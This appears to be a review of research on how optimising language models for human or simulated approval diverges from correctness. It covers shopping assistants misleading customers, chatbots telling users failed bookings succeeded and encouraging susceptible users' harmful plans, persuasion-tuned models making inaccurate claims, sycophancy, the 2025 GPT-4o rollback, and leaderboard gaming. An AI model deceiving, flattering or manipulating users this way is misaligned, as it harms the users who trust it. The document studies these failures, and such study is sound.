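A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement, yet their ratings were close to the maximum. During this training, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. The researchers found the same pattern with Llama-3-8B and in two other settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

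Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online, 100 per version. Participants asked the assistant about a product's features and price, decided whether to buy it, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

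| Measure | Model trained on ratings before the outcome | Model trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's first rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An experimenter who had only the first rating would have concluded that the two assistants were equally good, because the difference of 0.05 points is well within what chance would produce. People in both groups were judging claims they could not check. Once buyers were told one fact about their purchase, their ratings of the two assistants differed by more than a point.

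This test compared two trained models, and people rated the misleading assistant as highly as the more honest one. Because the test did not include the untrained model, it does not show that training raised people's ratings of the misleading assistant. The evidence for an increase comes from the simulated customers. To check the simulation, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and in all ten the majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since a simulator that matched the majority only three quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

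The participants also chose among prepared questions, read prepared answers and spent no money of their own. A real customer might have looked up the product before buying it.

Feedback given after the outcome still misses anything the outcome doesn't reveal. In another case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two suitable machines cost $950 and $770. The assistant trained on later feedback mentioned only the $950 machine and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. Someone who saw only that result would have no reason to complain about the extra $180.

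### Users who reward harmful advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies, and found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The feedback all came from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated most of them, and GPT-4o-mini simulated those who asked for advice about a risky action.

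In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In a setting modelled on therapy, simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it, which the chatbot learned to do within a few rounds of training.

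Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible.

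Ordinary quality checks could easily miss this. An evaluator who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Averaging feedback doesn't help either, because each user rates only their own conversation, so the ratings of more cautious users can't offset a susceptible user's rating of the same conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators offer some protection, since a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

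The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot then more often discouraged users from travelling, a behaviour the filter was less likely to catch.

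In the booking setting, the experiment's own records provide a clear independent reference, since they show that the booking failed. In the other settings, the researchers relied largely on GPT-4o-mini to decide whether replies were harmful, and it can have its own blind spots. More importantly, they designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training does with such feedback but not how often people give it. The researchers argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce the harmful behaviour. They did not train on real users because of the cost and ethical problems, so evidence about real users has to come from deployed chatbots, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

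### Rewarding changes of opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, made persuasion itself the goal. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between those who had a persuasive conversation and a control group.

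To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on real people's changes of opinion in 56,283 conversations, so that it could predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-n selection.

Another model with access to web search scored the accuracy of the chatbots' factual claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of claims, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is close agreement, but the checker was a version of GPT-4o, so it may have shared some errors with the GPT-4o chatbots it checked.

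| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model selects replies from Llama 3.1 models | up 2.3 points | down 2.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 models imitate successful conversations | no significant change | up 4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | up 3.5 points | down 12.5 points |

Without selection, the models in the first row had an average persuasive effect of 7.3 points, so the gain of 2.3 points increased it by about a third. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that selection raised the effect of the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9. Selection added only about 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

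The comparison of two GPT-4o versions is harder to interpret. The researchers believe the versions were the same size and differed only in their training after the initial stage, but OpenAI has not disclosed what that training was. The comparison therefore doesn't show the effect of rewarding a model for persuasion.

Persuasive models made more factual claims per conversation. In the conditions that combined the most effective methods, they made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. A participant would therefore have encountered nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

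Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They conclude that the inaccuracy was more likely a by-product of supplying so much information than a cause of the persuasion. Participants apparently found inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones.

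Nobody asked the participants which claims they believed, so the study gives no false positive rate. Someone could reject half of a chatbot's statistics and still move towards its position. Political opinions also have no answer key, so a change of opinion is not in itself an error or an improvement. This experiment has by far the most human participants of those in this section, but it measures persuasion rather than approval of a wrong answer.

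### When approval and correctness rose together

The table compares the main conditions. "Judges" means whoever supplied the response in the second column.

| What training or selection favoured | Response of the judges | Correctness or outcome | Judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers (Kirchner and colleagues) | less accurate verdicts | improved | people |
| Right answers that convince a small verifier (Kirchner and colleagues) | verdicts as accurate as at the start | improved about half as much | people |
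| Ratings before the outcome (Liang and colleagues) | higher ratings | worsened | simulated customers |
| Ratings after the outcome (Liang and colleagues) | higher ratings | improved | simulated customers |
| Feedback from susceptible users (Williams and colleagues) | better feedback | worsened | simulated users |
| Predicted change of opinion (Hackenburg and colleagues) | larger changes of opinion | slightly worse | people |

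Correctness improved whenever the reward depended on the right answer or on what the customer had actually bought. But rewarding models only for right answers made those answers harder for people to recognise as correct. Preventing this required a second reward for solutions that a weak checker could follow.

Judges approved of incorrect answers when the truth was unwelcome and they couldn't check it in time. A customer would rather hear that a cheap television has everything she wants, and a traveller would rather hear that his ticket is booked. In both cases the chatbot had the relevant facts and could have told the truth, but it learned to mislead. The reading model of Wen and colleagues, by contrast, usually lacked the text it needed. So far, the evidence from these chatbots comes from training on simulated feedback.

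Persuasiveness and accuracy can also rise together when the reward doesn't include an answer key. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same basic chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A more capable model has more true things to say, and this training did not favour the most persuasive replies. When replies were selected for persuasion, accuracy fell, but only by about two points. The much larger losses in the shopping experiment may reflect stronger optimisation, a task that gave false claims a greater advantage, or simulated customers who were easier to fool than real ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

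None of these experiments trained a model on real people's verdicts about whether its answers were correct. Kirchner et al. used an answer key, while Liang et al. and Williams et al. used simulated raters. Hackenburg et al. used real people's reactions, but those people were reporting their political opinions rather than checking facts.

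## Which errors human judges make in common

Some researchers study the judges directly, without training a model on their verdicts. In the most informative design, several people judge each answer, and researchers compare their verdicts with an independent record of which answers are wrong. This lets them tell shared errors from random ones.

Many studies report only an average, but a high average can be enough. Let F be the false positive rate. At most half of the judges accept an answer that the majority rejects, and at most all of them accept any other answer, so

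share of wrong answers that most judges accept ≥ 2F − 1

If F is 87%, a majority of judges accepts at least 74% of the wrong answers. If F is 40%, the formula gives no information. The judges might all accept the same 40% of wrong answers, or each wrong answer might fool a different 40% of the judges. A majority vote would correct the errors only in the second case.

### Answers that laypeople cannot check

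Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions that people had put to doctors on HealthTap, an online health service. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote new answers, and four physicians rated their accuracy. The ratings placed 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The researchers then showed 96 non-experts ten answers each, without saying who had written them:

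| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctor on HealthTap | 81% | 3.85 |

If every low-accuracy answer were wrong, the false positive rate would be 87%, and a large panel voting by majority would pass at least about three quarters of these answers. That would be strong evidence of a shared error.

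However, an answer could be placed in the low-accuracy group when one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may contain no definite mistake. The physicians also knew which answers came from a model. In a follow-up, physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors' answers, while those who knew rated GPT-3's significantly lower. Bias among the experts may therefore explain some of the apparent gullibility of laypeople.

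*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people catch language models' mistakes, even on easy questions. The study used models released between 2020 and 2023, from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and including the LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text processing, such as reformatting a schedule. Participants, mostly non-experts, marked outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

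Participants accepted wrong answers as correct at almost every level of difficulty. The exceptions were easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where answers are simple to check. Anyone can confirm that "ngiotuq" rearranges to "quoting", but few people know the largest city within 98 km of Altea in Spain. People recognised that hard questions were hard but did not reject answers to them often enough to make up for the models' higher error rate.

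The newer models in the study were also harder to judge. Early models often produced text that plainly didn't answer the question, whereas GPT-4 almost always gave a plausible answer, whether or not it was correct.

These results combine all participants, so they show how often people accepted wrong answers but not whether most people accepted the same ones. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of anecdotal examples of failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models, but those examples concern the models' reliability, not people's ability to notice mistakes.

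### A confident tone

Why do people accept some wrong answers more readily than others? Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of answers to find out. They used five models of that year, including Llama 2 13B Chat and Cohere's Command, to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked each output for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table gives the share of outputs marked as factually wrong, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer:

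| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about one in eleven errors in authoritative text, compared with more than half in cautious text.

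The researchers' figures are based on about 60 outputs per tone, so the differences between their three rates could be due to chance, but chance can't easily explain why they found so many more errors than the crowdworkers did in the ordinary and authoritative outputs. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, which is a reason for caution, although factual errors leave less room for interpretation than most things people rate.

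This error is shared. The undercount remained when Hosking and colleagues used the most common of several crowdworkers' verdicts on each output. In an earlier round of the study, the researchers considered agreement on factual errors good, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The crowdworkers' instructions told them to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking two outputs for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes on each pair.

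Crowdworkers' general impression of quality also affected their judgement of facts. In some trials the researchers included an answer to a different question. Crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the question.

More assertive responses also tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on such ratings could make models more assertive whether or not they become more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and sounded more assertive than Command at the same quality rating. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

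### Imitating a better model's style

A fluent style can have a similar effect. In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built such imitations from GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters. They asked 71 crowdworkers to compare the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and took the majority of three votes on each prompt. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

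On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the imitations had become worse than the models they started from:

| Model | Before imitating ChatGPT | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31% | |

The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 judged 98% of their answers to be authoritative in tone, up from 57% and the same share as ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation did so 81% of the time, up from 13%. Asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, it wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its account of the algorithms was completely wrong.

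Taking the majority of three votes did not remove this preference for style. GPT-4 showed the same trends as the crowdworkers when used as a judge, so replacing them with GPT-4 would not have exposed the problem either.

However, the crowdworkers rated responses to 255 other prompts, not answers to Natural Questions, and many of those prompts may have had no single right answer. The imitation models were also much better than the original LLaMA at following instructions. The study shows that a model can get ratings near ChatGPT's level with much weaker factual knowledge, but it doesn't give the share of wrong answers that the crowdworkers accepted.

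### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user who is mistaken. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people reward it. They collected 266 misconceptions and generated two kinds of reply to each, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed. To make the agreeable reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair. None of them had stated the misconception, so they had no belief of their own to defend.

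Sharma and colleagues found that people usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They ranked difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, assigned to each misconception being true. They mention collecting more people's preferences as a possible remedy, but that would help only with misconceptions on which most people choose the correction.

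The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human comparisons, made the same kind of mistake. It scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, and above an explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers also had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 replies to each of these misconceptions and used the reward model to pick the best. About 75% of the replies it picked were sycophantic. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies higher would still have picked sycophantic ones about 25% of the time, because the sycophantic model rarely wrote a truthful reply to some misconceptions.

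The pull towards agreement is much weaker in ordinary preference data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The gap below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

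| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 points | 14.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 points | 14.2 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 points | 4.1 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both replies agreed with the user equally. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable reply in about 59% of the remaining comparisons. Much of this preference is not an error, because a reply should agree with a valid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer flattery and models learn to flatter from them.

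The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly preferred replies that agreed with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. These voters judge replies to their own messages, so some of them were deciding whether a chatbot should have contradicted them. The preference varies with who votes and what they vote on, which suggests that this error is specific to particular groups and instructions rather than common to human judges in general.

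The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, and found that no single feature of a reply changed its chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was among the strongest, but truthfulness helped too. The large effects appeared only with replies selected from thousands for their persuasiveness. Ordinary preference data contain few such replies, but optimisation against a reward model searches for them.

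A model can also learn the wrong rule from correct verdicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, judges have good reason to reward agreement, but a reward model may still learn that agreement is good in general.

### Verdicts that people do not hold firmly

Other errors have no common direction. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted an experiment on "choice blindness", in which psychologists secretly swap what a person has chosen. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies and explained each choice on a second page. In four trials per person, that page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. People failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

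One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to Venus. The next page showed the reply they had rejected, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this reply for its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because the experiment swapped people's choices after they made them, which doesn't happen in ordinary annotation. The second page also didn't show the two replies side by side, and some people may have noticed the change without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment shows that a sensible written explanation is poor evidence that a judge had a firm reason for the verdict. It provides no evidence that people's verdicts lean towards any particular kind of answer.

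Wu next tested how unstable labelling affects a reward model by reversing a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF. The reward signal, which is the average difference in score between the preferred and the rejected reply, halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion. With 10% of labels reversed, the usual measure, accuracy, fell by only 0.9 points. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model ranks the two replies as people did.

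The Bradley–Terry–Luce formula explains how the signal can shrink so much while accuracy barely moves. Suppose 90% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A reward model that fits this exactly scores A about 2.2 points higher. If one label in six is reversed at random, the share preferring A becomes

0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/6 ≈ 77%

and the difference falls to about 1.2 points. A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher. With enough data, the order survives until half of the labels are reversed.

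Errors on close calls did much more damage. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score differences almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. Random errors also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between its scores and reply length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed, which made the labels no better than coin tosses.

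In a final test of best-of-n selection, Wu treated the reward model trained on the original labels as the gold standard, so the test measured only the harm from added noise.

### Inconsistency with a direction

The errors of inconsistent judges don't always cancel out. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0. For pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

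In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of requests, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. If the less consistent annotators' ratings were random noise, the two halves would have the same average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

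The 13-point difference isn't necessarily a 13-point error, because harmfulness has no answer key and so the data don't show that the consistent annotators were right. Part of the difference may also be arithmetic, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which is evidence against inattention as the explanation. They say it is an open question whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

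### Errors that follow working conditions

Judges who work under the same conditions could also drift in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If a share f of the labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing such a reply by δ, then

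observed preference = ordinary preference + f × δ

With f = 20% and δ = 15 points, the shift is 3 points however many annotators take part. Optimisation can enlarge it. If people would otherwise be evenly split, the shift gives the supportive reply an advantage of about 0.12 in the reward model's score. Under the ideal solution of the usual RLHF objective, this multiplies the odds of that reply by e^(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. At β = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

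Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. This makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for such shifts. An auditor with timestamps and annotator identifiers could test whether preferences drift during a session, or whether many annotators' preferences change at once after an influx of sensitive prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if the drift disappeared after the auditor controlled for topic, model version and instruction changes. Outsiders, who usually lack these records, could test whether models are unusually validating on prompts about distress but not on neutral ones. That evidence would be weaker, because a company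 might have designed its model to respond this way.

Psychological strain may change the labels people give when they compare chatbot replies, but nobody has shown that it does. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators.

### Would more time or expertise help?

These studies were not designed to isolate the effect of time or expertise. When a more careful group did better, it usually differed from the crowdworkers in several ways, so the evidence for the last column of the table is mostly indirect.

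| Error | Evidence that judges share it | Does more time or expertise reduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing factual errors in confident text (Hosking and colleagues) | Strong: it remained after several verdicts were combined | Probably: careful checking found many more errors, but the researchers had both more time and more knowledge |
| Taking a polished style for quality (Gudibande and colleagues) | Moderate: it remained after majority votes, but the study had no answer key for the rated answers | Untested: the researchers recommend using experts |
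| Trusting inaccurate medical answers (Shekar and colleagues) | Fairly strong: 87% approval, though "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong | Partly: physicians were stricter, but knowing the source affected their ratings |
| Passing wrong answers on easy and hard questions (Zhou and colleagues) | Incomplete: pooled results don't show whether the same answers fool most people | Errors were rarer where checking was easy; expertise untested |
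| Preferring a convincing reply that confirms a misconception (Sharma and colleagues) | Moderate: people were less reliable on harder misconceptions, though they usually chose the correction | Untested: judges had no internet access |
| Preferring agreement in general (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Weak: the effect is small, varies between datasets and is often appropriate | Untested: the annotators and their instructions may matter more |
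| Failing to notice a swapped choice (Wu) | Common, but with no shared direction | Untested |
| Inconsistent annotators giving lower harm ratings (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Moderate evidence of a shared direction, but no answer key to show that it is an error | Untested |
| Preferences shifting under stressful work (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk) | None yet | Untested: the proposed audit looks at exposure and working conditions |

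## Approval and correctness in deployed chatbots

Unlike paid annotators, users of a deployed chatbot judge answers to their own questions. They know what they meant to ask and may also know what answer they hoped for. Companies collect their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and public websites collect their votes between competing models. These records come from real use but rarely include an answer key.

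### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too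 much focus on short-term feedback.

Adding a new reward signal can make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one, even if nobody changes the old signal. Suppose the old signal scores the candid reply one point higher, while users' ratings score the flattering reply two points higher. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply scores higher overall once users' ratings have more than a third of the weight. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not give the weights it used.

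Before the release, OpenAI had checked the model in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Behaviour in conversation, judged against OpenAI's written principles | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
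| Specific test for sycophancy | | Not part of the release process |

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on the same kind of rating. If users liked flattery, it would raise the scores in both. The offline evaluations could miss flattery for a different reason. A mathematics test, for example, has an independent answer key, but a model can get every answer right and still flatter its users.

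The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's principles well. Some worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against good test results and satisfied users, and released the model because the users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

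The testers evidently noticed something that the ratings didn't reflect. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel similar unease about updates that turn out to be harmless, so we can't judge from this case alone how reliable their impressions are.

User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to withdraw the release completely. A rating of a single reply can't record how someone feels about a chatbot after a week, and OpenAI planned, among other remedies, to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

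It is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified it, and reports no training run that removed this signal and kept the other changes. Experiments by Williams and colleagues with simulated users make the explanation plausible. OpenAI does not say in either of its accounts whether the model made more factual errors, so the case is evidence about flattery and bad advice rather than about wrong answers that users believed.

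### Chatbot Arena's corrections for style

The website Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes between anonymous models into a public ranking with the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, giving each model a single score. In August 2024 the group that ran the site added a correction for style, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. In simplified form, the corrected formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B + γ × style difference)))

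The style features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two replies' values by the sum of those values, so 20 extra words matter more between two short replies than between two long ones. A regression then estimates the models' scores and the strength of each style effect, γ, from the same votes.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal competitor wins about 56% of the votes, and a reply one standard deviation higher in its use of lists wins about 51%. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because replies with lists tend to be longer.

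The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the correction. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but in the regression with all the style features, the coefficients for tone were small, between −0.043 and 0.029. The number of emoji had almost no effect.

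These corrections don't measure how often voters prefer a wrong answer. The regression has no information about correctness, so it doesn't correct for any advantage that a false claim gives a reply of ordinary length and format. It can also overcorrect. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make a reply both longer and better, and the regression may attribute some of that improvement to length.

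### Llama 4's two rankings

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) for an "experimental chat version" of the model. This version ranked second. The downloadable version ranked only 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

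In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which the model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted replies, with frequent emoticons. Correcting for style moved it only from second to fifth place, so length and formatting probably explain only part of its advantage over the released version. The rest could come from other features that voters like or from better answers.

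Tests that don't depend on votes gave the released version mixed results. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Decoder reports that it scored 28.1% on a test of understanding long stories, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Without the same tests for the experimental version, we can't tell whether tuning for votes made the model less accurate. The gap between the two versions' voter rankings shows how far a developer can raise approval by training for it.

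Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site in a single month before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Publishing only the best result amounts to best-of-n selection among whole models, with voters supplying the reward, so some of the winner's lead will be luck. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the boost from luck is small, around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such scores, an 11-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 51.6% of votes against it.

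Arena's reply deals only with random error, not with a lead that comes from something most voters overrate, such as a confident tone.

Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer can gain from the site's data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and measured its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from the site. They also gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

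| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the model's knowledge did not improve. Arena objects that a language model, rather than voters, gave the verdicts on ArenaHard. The model may also have become better at the kind of request people make on the site, which MMLU doesn't test. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking with its own models.

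### Citations that do not support the claim

Chatbots that search the web attach links to their claims, so a voter could in principle check them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied whether votes reflect such checks. Over seven weeks in early 2025 they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models with web search. They used the same kind of regression as Chatbot Arena's style correction. The last column below again assumes that one unit is one standard deviation:

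| Feature of the reply | Coefficient | Votes won with one unit more, other things equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Miroyan and colleagues retrieved the pages cited in about 800 conversations and had a language model judge whether each one supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim it was cited for. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes. The researchers conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users.

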